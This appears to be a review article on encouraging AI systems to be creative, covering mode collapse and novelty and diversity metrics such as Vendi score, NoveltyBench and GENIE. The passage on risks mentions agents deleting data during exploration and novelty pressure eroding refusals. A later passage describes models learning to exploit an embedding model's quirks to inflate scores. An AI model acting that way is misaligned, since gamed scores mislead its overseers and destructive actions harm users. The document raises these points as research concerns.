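# Encouraging AI systems to be creative: measures of novelty, methods and risks

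## What a creativity programme is and why AI models repeat themselves

A creativity programme is any organised effort to make the outputs or behaviour of an AI system more novel. Its aim may be better fiction, a longer list of research hypotheses, or software agents that find solutions nobody has tried. The system is usually a language model, the kind behind a chatbot. An operator can change the model's instructions, train it further with a reward for novelty, or use it in an open-ended search, a loop that keeps generating candidates and building on the ones worth keeping. All three methods respond to the complaint that language models repeat themselves.

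Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model for a short story starting with the phrase "Without a goodbye". All three stories opened with "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". In each, a man named Liam is left behind, and only the props differ (a favourite mug, a note on the fridge, a half-read book). A request for a joke about coffee produced the same pun five times out of five. When the researchers instead asked for several answers with a probability attached to each, the model wrote stories about a friend's curt email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going dark and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. The model could write other kinds of story, but the ordinary request almost never produced them.

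### What counts as creative

Psychologists mostly define a creative idea as one that is original and effective, which Runco and Jaeger (2012) called the standard definition. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, likewise requires ideas to be novel and valuable. Novelty isn't enough because it is easy to achieve. A meaningless string of letters may be new, and Kant already allowed for "original nonsense". Boden adds that a computer can endlessly combine familiar concepts in new ways, but it is hard to get combinations worth having.

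Value in this sense need not mean moral goodness. Philosophers have long argued over creative murders and creative accounting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes several responses. Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind, as a torture method can be. Paisley Livingston requires only that it be an effective means to its intended end. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value condition altogether. A new and effective fraud is creative on any of these views, so a programme meant to produce harmless results needs a separate requirement for harmlessness.

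An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new to the world. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The thought is psychologically creative because it is new to her, but it is not historically creative because Shakespeare had it first. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) use the psychological sense to study language models because a researcher can record what a model has produced before, whereas hardly anyone can check an idea against the whole of human thought, outside special cases such as open conjectures in mathematics.

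That choice sets a lower bar than it may seem to. A language model was very likely trained on *Macbeth*. If it produces the knitting image for the first time, a test against its earlier outputs will count the image as novel, although the girl earned credit for it because she had not read the play. Any claim of novelty therefore needs a stated reference set, the texts used for comparison.

Boden also sorts creativity by how it comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or theory. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style or theory. Kekulé, for example, had to give up the assumption that carbon atoms form open chains before he could propose a ring structure for benzene. Most automatic measures of novelty detect only that two texts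 differ, not whether the difference comes from new rules or just new wording.

### Deviation, diversity and exploration

Suppose a model, asked ten times for a metaphor about time, compares it to a river every time. If those ten answers are the reference set, "time is a glacier" has high deviation because it lies far from them. Now suppose a modified model compares time to a glacier in all ten answers. Each answer deviates from the reference set, but the new set has no diversity because its members do not differ from one another. Albalak and colleagues call a response creative when it deviates from the reference set and is of high quality, and they call a system creative when it reliably produces such responses and these also vary among themselves.

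Exploration means choosing actions whose results are uncertain. An agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) asked to speed up a slow program can apply the fix that worked last week, or it can rewrite the way the program stores its data without knowing whether that will help. The rewrite is exploration, even if everything the agent writes along the way is dull. An untested command takes effect when it runs, whereas a strange metaphor has no effect until somebody reads it. Whether exploring agents act less safely is therefore a separate question from whether varied text is less safe, and each needs its own evidence.

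### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different answers. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, and raising it evens out the probabilities. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, these become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. At 0 the software always takes the likelier token. A high temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, including the nonsensical ones, so beyond some point the text becomes incoherent.

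To compare answers by meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

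A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which comes next, people rate or compare answers, and developers train the model to produce answers more like those the raters liked. Developers often first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts the ratings, and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Reinforcement learning can also use other rewards, such as a passed software test or a novelty score.

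### Mode collapse and its causes

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer each time even when many answers are acceptable. The name comes from statistics, where the mode is the most common value. Zhang and colleagues measured it at different stages of training in Tulu-3 70B, an open model with a published version from each stage. They had each version continue poems and scored diversity as 100% minus the average cosine similarity of the continuations. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary direct prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Some of the lost diversity was not useful, because base models often drift off topic, which raises the score.

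Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to the raters. Psychologists have found in many settings that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share that habit, they will give the more conventional of two equally good answers the higher rating. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model assigned to it. More typical answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. Correctness is only one part of quality, so some of the effect may come from typical answers also being clearer, but its direction was the same with both base models they used.

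A short piece of mathematics explains why a mild preference can do so much. Write the reward as true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model, where α is the strength of the taste for the familiar. HelpSteer gave estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best the model can then do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

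(base probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The exponential term is the same for all equally useful answers, so it cancels out and leaves the base probability raised to a power greater than one. If α equals β, the power is 2, and two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up at 0.94 and 0.06, the same result as halving the temperature. A weaker penalty sharpens the distribution further. Creative tasks often have many equally good answers, so the preference for familiar text determines which ones become more likely.

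This cannot be the whole explanation, because about 70% of the fall in Tulu-3's score came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was only imitating examples. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) propose that the examples are too narrow. They had models of several sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the settings, genres, character names and other features varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In the researchers' own training runs, more fine-tuning examples also meant less diversity. In their view, a larger model learns the narrow range of its examples more exactly.

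There is some evidence that training on broader examples helps. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers did, for three of the four models. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied. Fine-tuning seems to pass on the diversity of its data, whether high or low. Mode collapse would then be a consequence of choices that developers can change, provided they have data with the variety they want. Survey researchers have such data, but someone looking for ideas that nobody has had yet does not.

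### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that consulting several models reduces repetition less than one would expect. They collected 26,000 real user requests that have many acceptable answers, picked 100, and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity still ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, wrote descriptions of an iPhone case that shared whole phrases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

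Those similarity figures need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, but offer this only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter baseline to answers that the original study had collected from a different pool, 43 freely downloadable models. It compares pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already score about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them pass 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same chatty register, but not all of it, because same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Simple counts also show strong concentration, with 80.5% of a fresh sample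 of 750 time metaphors from 15 models using a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study includes human metaphors for comparison.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with people and counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests of the form "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree request, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80%. When asked to pick a word, the models gave "serendipity" 46% of the time. Everyday usage doesn't explain this, since 112 of the 122 words they gave are more common in ordinary text. In the 20 categories for which Parikh could look up what people name first, the top answer made up an average of 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the people's. The comparison is loose because the people were American undergraduates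 in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers, which would have widened the gap.

Parikh also put the census requests to each training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, which helps show what causes collapse. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models was 23% for the base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 58% after preference training. As with Tulu-3, most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. The base model already ranked that common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning strengthened an existing tendency.

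Asking AI models for something unusual can move them off their usual answer without making their answers much more varied. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name a fruit" produced four different answers and "Name an unusual fruit" produced twelve. Almost none of the replies to the second request were the usual apple, but durian made up 44% of them and rambutan 34%, and the top three answers together made up 84%. The same pattern appears when models depart from their favourite answer unprompted. When asked for a condiment, models that didn't say ketchup said mustard 91% of the time. Anyone running a creativity programme who judges outputs one at a time will miss this repetition, because a single answer of "durian" seems fresh.

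### Three places to intervene, four things to watch

Prompting is the lightest kind of creativity programme. It changes the request or the sampling settings but not the model's parameters, so an operator can undo it quickly. Training for novelty changes the parameters and can affect how the model responds to requests that have nothing to do with creativity. Open-ended search stores the results of each round and uses them in the next. If the model is an agent, a round may include actions on real systems.

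Encouraging AI systems to be creative could cause harm in several ways. Post-training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and refusals are among their most standard answers, so pressure towards unusual answers might produce more harmful content. It might also produce more falsehoods, because an invented fact can easily be more novel than a true one. Agents that try untested things might take harmful actions, such as deleting data they were meant to reorganise. Any system that becomes more varied may also become less predictable, which would make pre-release tests a weaker guide to its behaviour after release. Experiments on stories and jokes can provide some evidence about harmful content and falsehood, but very little about harmful actions, which need to be studied in tests where an agent can cause damage.

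## Measuring novelty with automatic scores

A creativity programme can produce far more text than its operators can read, so they usually rely on automatic scores. Designing a score means deciding what to score, what to compare it with and how to keep bad outputs from counting as novel. These decisions can reverse a conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 papers on evaluating the creativity of language models and points out that larger models do better in research that compares outputs with web text, but worse in research that compares a model's outputs with one another. Both findings can be true, because a model may write a sentence that appears nowhere online and then repeat it in every answer.

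In an invented example, a model responds four times to a request for a metaphor about time. Answer A compares time to a river, B to a stream and C to a thief, while D is a jumble of words. An embedding model gives these cosine distances between the answers: AB 0.1, AC 0.6, AD 0.7, BC 0.6, BD 0.7 and CD 0.5.

### What to score and what to compare it with

Some scores use n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), so they detect new wording regardless of its meaning. Others measure how far each text as a whole is from a reference set. Detecting repetition, such as the many durians in Parikh's census, requires a score for the whole set of answers.

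The reference set can contain the model's own ordinary answers, other models' answers, human writing or a large part of the web. An operator who wants to know whether a new prompt changes a model's habits needs that model's earlier answers, while a publisher worried about copying needs the web. The reference texts should also resemble the outputs in kind and length. *GENIE* (2026), a study of novelty in fiction, used reference stories averaging 488 words. One prompting method appeared to improve novelty most, but its stories averaged only 98 words, so the researchers did not trust the comparison.

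### Distance from the reference set

The simplest score for a single answer y is its average distance from n reference answers:

mean deviation = [d(y, r₁) + d(y, r₂) + … + d(y, rₙ)] / n

The alternative is its distance from the closest one:

nearest deviation = the smallest of d(y, r₁), d(y, r₂), …, d(y, rₙ)

Albalak and colleagues trained their models using an answer's mean deviation from eight reference answers and evaluated them using its deviation from the nearest of 64. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose seven of eight reference answers compare time to a river, one compares it to a glacier, and the two images are 0.6 apart. A new answer that repeats the glacier has a mean deviation of about 0.53 but a nearest deviation of 0. Nearest deviation is the better test of whether an answer is new, but it can fall and not rise as the reference set grows. An operator who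 adds reference answers halfway through a programme may therefore record a drop in novelty when the model has not changed.

To score a set of answers, *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) removes the invalid ones, then averages each remaining answer's distance to the nearest entry in a fixed list of common answers. It uses "originality" only for this average and reports diversity separately.

All of these scores inherit the faults of the embedding model, which is sensitive to a text's length and style as well as its meaning. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that longer texts get embeddings closer to one another, whatever they are about, so a programme that makes answers shorter could raise its novelty score without producing new ideas. Albalak and colleagues checked for both length and style by recording the length of answers, their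 use of headings and lists, and the frequency of function words such as "of" and "but", which carry little information about the topic. One of their trained models gave answers averaging 23 tokens, down from 261, so its high deviation may partly reflect brevity.

### Mean distance within a set

The same distances can measure diversity if they are taken between the answers themselves. Mean pairwise distance is the sum of the distances over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs. The four time metaphors form six pairs whose distances add up to 3.2, which gives a mean of 0.53. Answer D, which is jumbled nonsense, makes the model seem more diverse. Without it, three pairs remain and the mean falls to 0.43.

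Repetition can also lower this score when the number of ideas stays the same. Two unrelated answers have a mean distance of 1. If the model gives each of them twice, the mean drops to 0.67, because two of the six pairs are now identical. The score also rises less with each added idea. If a large sample divides evenly into unrelated groups, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Going from four ideas to eight is a large gain for anyone looking for ideas, but it raises the mean by only about 0.125.

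### Counting distinct answers

Counting the answers that differ in substance avoids the flattening. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,100 prompts for which people would give many different answers. It treats two answers as different only if a user who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent.

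They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. It matched the human labels on 79% of the other 100. A program then compares each answer in turn with a randomly chosen member of every existing cluster, puts it in the first cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of clusters among k answers. In the example, the river and the stream would probably share a cluster, so the count would be three with the jumbled answer and two without it.

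To include quality, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues imagine a user who reads the answers in order and asks for another with probability p, which they set to 0.8. An answer from a cluster that has already appeared is worth nothing. Any other answer i is worth its quality uᵢ, a rating from 1 to 10 that comes from a reward model. The combined score is

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ, summed over the answers that open a new cluster.

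Suppose answers A and B each score 8, C scores 6 and D scores 1. A contributes 8, B contributes nothing because it repeats A, C contributes 0.64 × 6 and D contributes 0.512 × 1. After scaling, the utility is 4.2. If B had been equally good but different from A, the utility would have been 6.4. A model can give more distinct answers than another and still have lower utility. Among the 20 models in the original test, which are now old, the tiny Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.7 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.8. Llama-3.1-405B gave 3.2 distinct answers and had a utility of 3.4.

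Cluster counts treat two answers as either the same idea or different ideas, with no partial similarity, and the classifier was wrong about one pair in five. The count also ignores proportions, so ninety answers about rivers and ten about thieves score the same as fifty of each.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology, the effective number of species in a habitat. Ten equally common species give 10, but if one species makes up nearly all the animals, the number is close to 1. Texts are not sorted into species, so the Vendi Score is calculated from how similar the texts are to each other.

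For n answers, the calculation begins with a square table K that has one row and one column per answer. Each cell holds the similarity of two answers, here 1 minus their distance. Dividing every cell by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, they are the shares of the set that lie along independent directions of meaning. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread:

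Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where 0 ln 0 counts as 0.

Four identical answers have eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of exp(0) = 1. Two unrelated pairs of identical answers have eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0 and a score of exp(ln 2) = 2. Four unrelated answers have four eigenvalues of ¼ and a score of 4. The eigenvalues for the time metaphors are about 0.61, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.03, which give a Vendi score of 2.7. The score drops to 2.0 without the nonsense, since the river and the stream together count for little more than one answer. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated ideas doubles the score, but giving every answer twice doesn't change it.

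The nonsense still raised the score, and Friedman and Dieng say users should pair the score with a measure of quality. Rare answers also add little to the score. If rivers and thieves are completely unrelated, ninety answers of one kind and ten of the other score 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula with a setting called the order, which controls how much rare items count. At order 0.1 the same hundred answers score 1.90, close to the actual number of kinds, two. At infinite order they score 1.11, because only the largest eigenvalue matters. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. *PLDiv* (2026), which compares four diversity scores, likewise links the ordinary Vendi score to exact duplication.

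The Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng's "effective number", can undercount different ideas when the similarities come from text embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between different ideas, and at that level ten different ideas would have a Vendi score of only 3.2. In practice, when Albalak and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from Qwen3-8B, an open model, the NoveltyBench classifier found 18.1 clusters on average, while the Vendi score was 2.12.

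A Vendi score therefore means little on its own. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model. It computes the score for each prompt before averaging, because pooling answers to different prompts would also count the variety of the prompts. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) repeats its comparison with five embedding models. Its conclusions about which methods worked remained the same, which is better evidence than any single score.

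### Semantic entropy

The scores so far treat every sampled answer alike. Semantic entropy also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, designed it to detect when a model is unsure. They sample several answers and group those that mean the same thing, which they define as each implying the other in the context of the question. A small language model trained to recognise implication does the grouping. It agreed with human labels on 93% and 96% of pairs from two sets of factual questions. The probability p(c) of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, and

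semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers count as one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The exponential of 0.33 is about 1.4, the same as the Vendi score of the ninety rivers and ten thieves. The two methods use the same calculation when any two items are treated as either identical or completely different.

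In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) turned this test for uncertainty into a creativity score. The models they tested solved practical problems with everyday objects, developed research ideas and wrote stories, one step at a time. At each step, the researchers sampled ten continuations, computed their semantic entropy and added the most probable continuation to the solution. The final score is the average entropy across all steps. It therefore describes the alternatives open to the model, and the finished solution may be quite ordinary because it consists of the most probable continuations.

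High entropy can be a sign of invention or of confusion. A model might spread its probability over five cities because it hasn't learned the capital of France, or over five good plots for a story, and the entropy formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. Tan and colleagues therefore use a panel of judge models, which are language models that score another model's output, to decide whether each finished solution works.

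Long answers are also harder to score. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so raw probabilities are hard to compare across lengths. Mutual implication is a strict test for long texts, because two tellings of one story usually differ in some detail and would then count as separate meanings. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a looser test, in which two answers count as similar if a judge model rates them similar in both orders. Any chain of similar answers then forms one cluster, so if a river is rated similar to a journey and a journey to a story, all three count as one idea.

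### Overlap with existing text

Nobody can compute a text's distance to every document on the web, so *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much of the text one could assemble from phrases that are already online. L-uniqueness is the share of a text's words that do not belong to any phrase of L or more words found in the reference corpus. The paper's Creativity Index adds up L-uniqueness over a range of values of L.

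For example, a ten-word sentence might contain one six-word phrase from the web and no other match of five words or more. For L = 5 and L = 6, four of the ten words are unique, so the L-uniqueness is 0.4. For L = 7 there is no match, so the L-uniqueness is 1. The index over these three lengths is the sum, 1.8 out of a possible 3.

Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents, as their corpus. Their search program, DJ Search, finds the longest match that starts at each word and reuses that result for the next word, which keeps the number of look-ups below twice the length of the text. It can also count close paraphrases as matches, which it identifies by comparing the embeddings of individual words. Preference training lowered the index by 30.1% when only exact matches counted but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too, so most of the measured loss was in wording.

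The index is reliable only if the corpus contains the model's training data. GPT-4 was trained on private data and on pages two years newer than RedPajama, so phrases it had memorised could pass as original. Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the web corpus with text generated by three other language models of similar age, and human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. That comparison favours the humans because language models write alike, so a corpus of their output will contain more of what another language model would write. The human texts also came from published professionals.

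Wang and colleagues use a related measure, but they apply it to the request as well as the answer. They picture a reference distribution that gives every pair of request x and answer y a probability:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

A pair can be improbable because the request is unusual, the answer is unusual for that request, or both. They call these improbable regions the long tail. Since nobody can calculate such probabilities exactly, they instead use the share of a text's four-word phrases that never occur in the Pile, a public collection of training text from 2020. They average the novelty of the answers from all 26 models in their study, then take the geometric mean of that average and the novelty of the request.

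In their account, creativity is novelty multiplied by quality, so raising quality by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score on a task with novelty 0.9, but 0.03 on a task with novelty 0.3. From this they derive an inexpensive test, q@Tail, which is a model's average quality on the most novel fraction of an existing benchmark. Among 1,000 mathematics problems, the most novel selection overlapped with the most difficult by 7%, less than a random selection did, so the test does not simply pick the hardest tasks. But because every model faces the same tasks, q@Tail measures how well a model handles unusual work, and a model could score well with entirely conventional answers.

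Both phrase-based scores measure how rare the wording is, so an old idea in new words scores high, as does gibberish. When Wang and colleagues doubled the sampling temperature of four small models, the share of unseen phrases rose from 0.45 to 0.61 while average quality fell from 0.51 to 0.22. A fixed corpus also becomes outdated. For example, a plain news report about an event after 2020 contains phrases that cannot be in the Pile.

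### Finding out what is new about a text

An editor cannot tell from a single novelty score whether a story has a new plot or just an odd setting. *GENIE* scores six features of fiction separately: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each writing prompt, a language model generates about 17 questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each to one feature. Another model answers them for the new story and for every story in the reference set. A judge model then rates how much the new story's answer to each question differs from each reference answer. A question's score is the average of these ratings, and a feature's score is the average over its questions. Questions that a story leaves unanswered do not count, and a filter removes incoherent stories, which would otherwise score as highly novel.

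The researchers also used their features to examine other scores. They had a model rewrite 100 stories, changing one feature at a time and the rest as little as possible. They also had it paraphrase the stories without changing the content. A good measure of content should change after the rewrites but not after the paraphrases. The table gives the change in each score in standard deviations (Cohen's d). For *GENIE*, it is the change in the score for the rewritten feature.

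| What changed | GENIE | Mean cosine distance | Creativity Index | NoveltyBench clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Wording only (paraphrase) | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

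The Creativity Index rose more for a paraphrase than for a new plot. The NoveltyBench classifier, which is designed to ignore superficial differences, responded more to paraphrases than to any real change, although its developers built it for much shorter texts. A paraphrase changed cosine distance twice as much as a new plot did, even though cosine distance passed the researchers' statistical test for ignoring paraphrases.

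*GENIE* had an advantage in this comparison, since its own features defined the changes. Some rewrites also changed more than the intended feature, because telling a story from another character's perspective tends to alter the plot. The method needs many model calls, and its developers have tested it only on fiction. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a rise in embedding distance or phrase novelty as proof of new ideas.

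### Removing weak and familiar answers before measuring spread

A score can multiply novelty by quality, as Wang and colleagues' formula does, but then a very unusual answer of poor quality can tie with a good answer that is only slightly unusual, because 0.9 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.9. Albalak and colleagues use cut-offs instead. For each prompt, they discard every answer whose quality is below the average for the model's ordinary answers, and every answer within a cosine distance of 0.2 of its nearest reference answer. They then compute the Vendi score of the remaining answers or count their clusters, and call these measures the filtered Vendi score and filtered distinct clusters.

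Filtering can change how systems compare. Two trained models produced almost the same number of clusters from 64 answers, 37.1 and 39.5, but after filtering, 6.0 and 16.1 remained.

The time metaphors show the reason for avoiding mean pairwise distance at this stage. The quality filter removes the jumbled answer, leaving a mean distance of 0.43 and a Vendi score of 1.99. If the river is also removed for being too close to a reference answer, and the stream narrowly passes, only the stream and the thief remain. The mean distance then rises to 0.60, as if losing an answer had made the set more diverse, whereas the Vendi score falls to 1.84.

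The cut-offs are open to question. Albalak and colleagues based the figure of 0.2 on similarities that Jiang and colleagues had measured. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some pairs of different ideas are closer together than that, so the filter probably discards some new answers. A similarity of 0.8 from one embedding model may also correspond to a different figure from another. The quality cut-off is strict too, since many of the model's ordinary answers would fail it. Albalak and colleagues also vary both cut-offs over their full range and add up the filtered scores, so that the result depends less on any one setting. An operator with a particular use in mind may still prefer fixed cut-offs, provided they are set before the results come in.

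If developers train a model to produce texts that an embedding model places far apart, the trained model may learn to exploit that embedding model's quirks, for instance with phrasing that increases the distances but that readers would barely notice. Scoring the result with the same embedding model would count the exploit as creativity. Albalak and colleagues therefore trained with one embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and evaluated with another, from Jina AI. They also used a reward model to rate quality during training and a separate judge model to rate it afterwards. A second embedding model is unlikely to share every quirk of the first, but if both place short texts further apart than long ones, a model that has learned to be brief will score well on both.

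## Checking novelty scores against human judgement and real discoveries

A second embedding model can catch a system that has learned to exploit the first, but it can't show that either model measures what people mean by creativity. Researchers have investigated this by giving AI systems the tests that psychologists use on people, comparing automatic scores with experts' ratings, and looking at what happens when people try the ideas.

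### Tests designed for people

Many psychological tests of creativity measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to an open question. In the alternative uses task, a person has a limited time to list uses for a common object, such as a brick, and human raters score the list. In the divergent association task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list by computing the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings of the first seven valid words. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the other.

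The association task is hard for people because words bring related words to mind. Someone who has just written "dog" will probably think of "cat" next. A program that draws nouns at random from a dictionary has no such associations, so it can produce unrelated words without any talent. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared 500 random lists drawn from WordNet, a large database of English words, with lists from 15 models dating from 2022 to 2025. None of the models beat the random lists at any temperature. Most kinds of model scored higher when the prompt named the test and told them to maximise the score, so familiarity with the test also helps.

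Their conditional version of the task adds a cue word, and each of the ten nouns must relate to it while still differing from the others. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. A model's novelty score counts only if its words are closer to their cues, on average, than random words are. This threshold removed the random lists from the ranking but none of the models. Smaller and cheaper models generally ranked higher, while the larger models' words were closer to the cue and varied less.

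The scoring rule partly explains that ranking. Once a model has passed the threshold, it gains nothing from choosing apt words, so loosely related words tend to score better. The threshold is also low, since a model only has to do better than chance. Nakajima and colleagues collected 99 lists from 11 people as a guide to how humans balance the two demands, but people given the same cue differed so much in novelty that the average is a poor target. The ranking also depends on the embedding model. Of the four that Nakajima and colleagues tried, three ranked the models in much the same order, and the fourth produced an unrelated order.

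### Imagining an alien

The psychologist Thomas Ward found in 1994 that most people who invent a creature from another planet give it legs, two matching sides and a central nervous system. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gave Ward's task to ten recent models. For each description, three judge models counted how many of ten features, including movement, body covering and reproduction, differ in kind from those of Earth animals. A creature with six legs gets no point for movement because it still walks, but one that rolls gets a point. The score runs from 0 to 10, and a feature the description leaves out gets no point.

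Each model wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts. Average scores ranged from 3.28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to 6.55 for Ministral 3 14B, a small open model. On the plainest prompt, which only asks for a detailed description of a creature on an alien planet, the models averaged between 2.16 and 6.88, and 100 people recruited online averaged 1.93. This is weak evidence that models are more imaginative than people, because people paid a small fixed sum have good reason to write briefly, and every feature they leave out counts as Earth-like. Length also complicates the comparison between models. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had fairly similar overall scores, 5.42 and 4.97, but Grok described 0.60 departures from Earth-like features per 100 tokens and DeepSeek described 0.09.

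Comparing each model's scores across prompts is more informative. When the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, every model scored at least 8.68. GPT-6 Luna scored 2.16 on the plain prompt and 8.82 on this one, so its ordinary answers were a poor guide to what it could produce on request. The higher score doesn't show that it invented those creatures, because models are trained on a lot of science fiction and the score can't distinguish a remembered alien from a new one.

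### Scientists rate ideas drawn from their own papers

Judging a research idea takes knowledge of the field, so Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses about the problems in their own papers. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, factual background and hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background text that gave those hypotheses away, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses from what was left. Each author who agreed to take part received five of the AI hypotheses for their own paper and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to pursue it.

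6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. The participants all knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers, but this was true of every hypothesis they compared.

Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each rated by a single scientist, and tested whether various automatic scores picked the one that the scientist had found more novel. Scores for unseen phrases and for distance in meaning, which are similar to those that creativity programmes use, were right only about half the time. These scores may still measure unusual wording or subject matter correctly, while scientists mean something else by a novel hypothesis.

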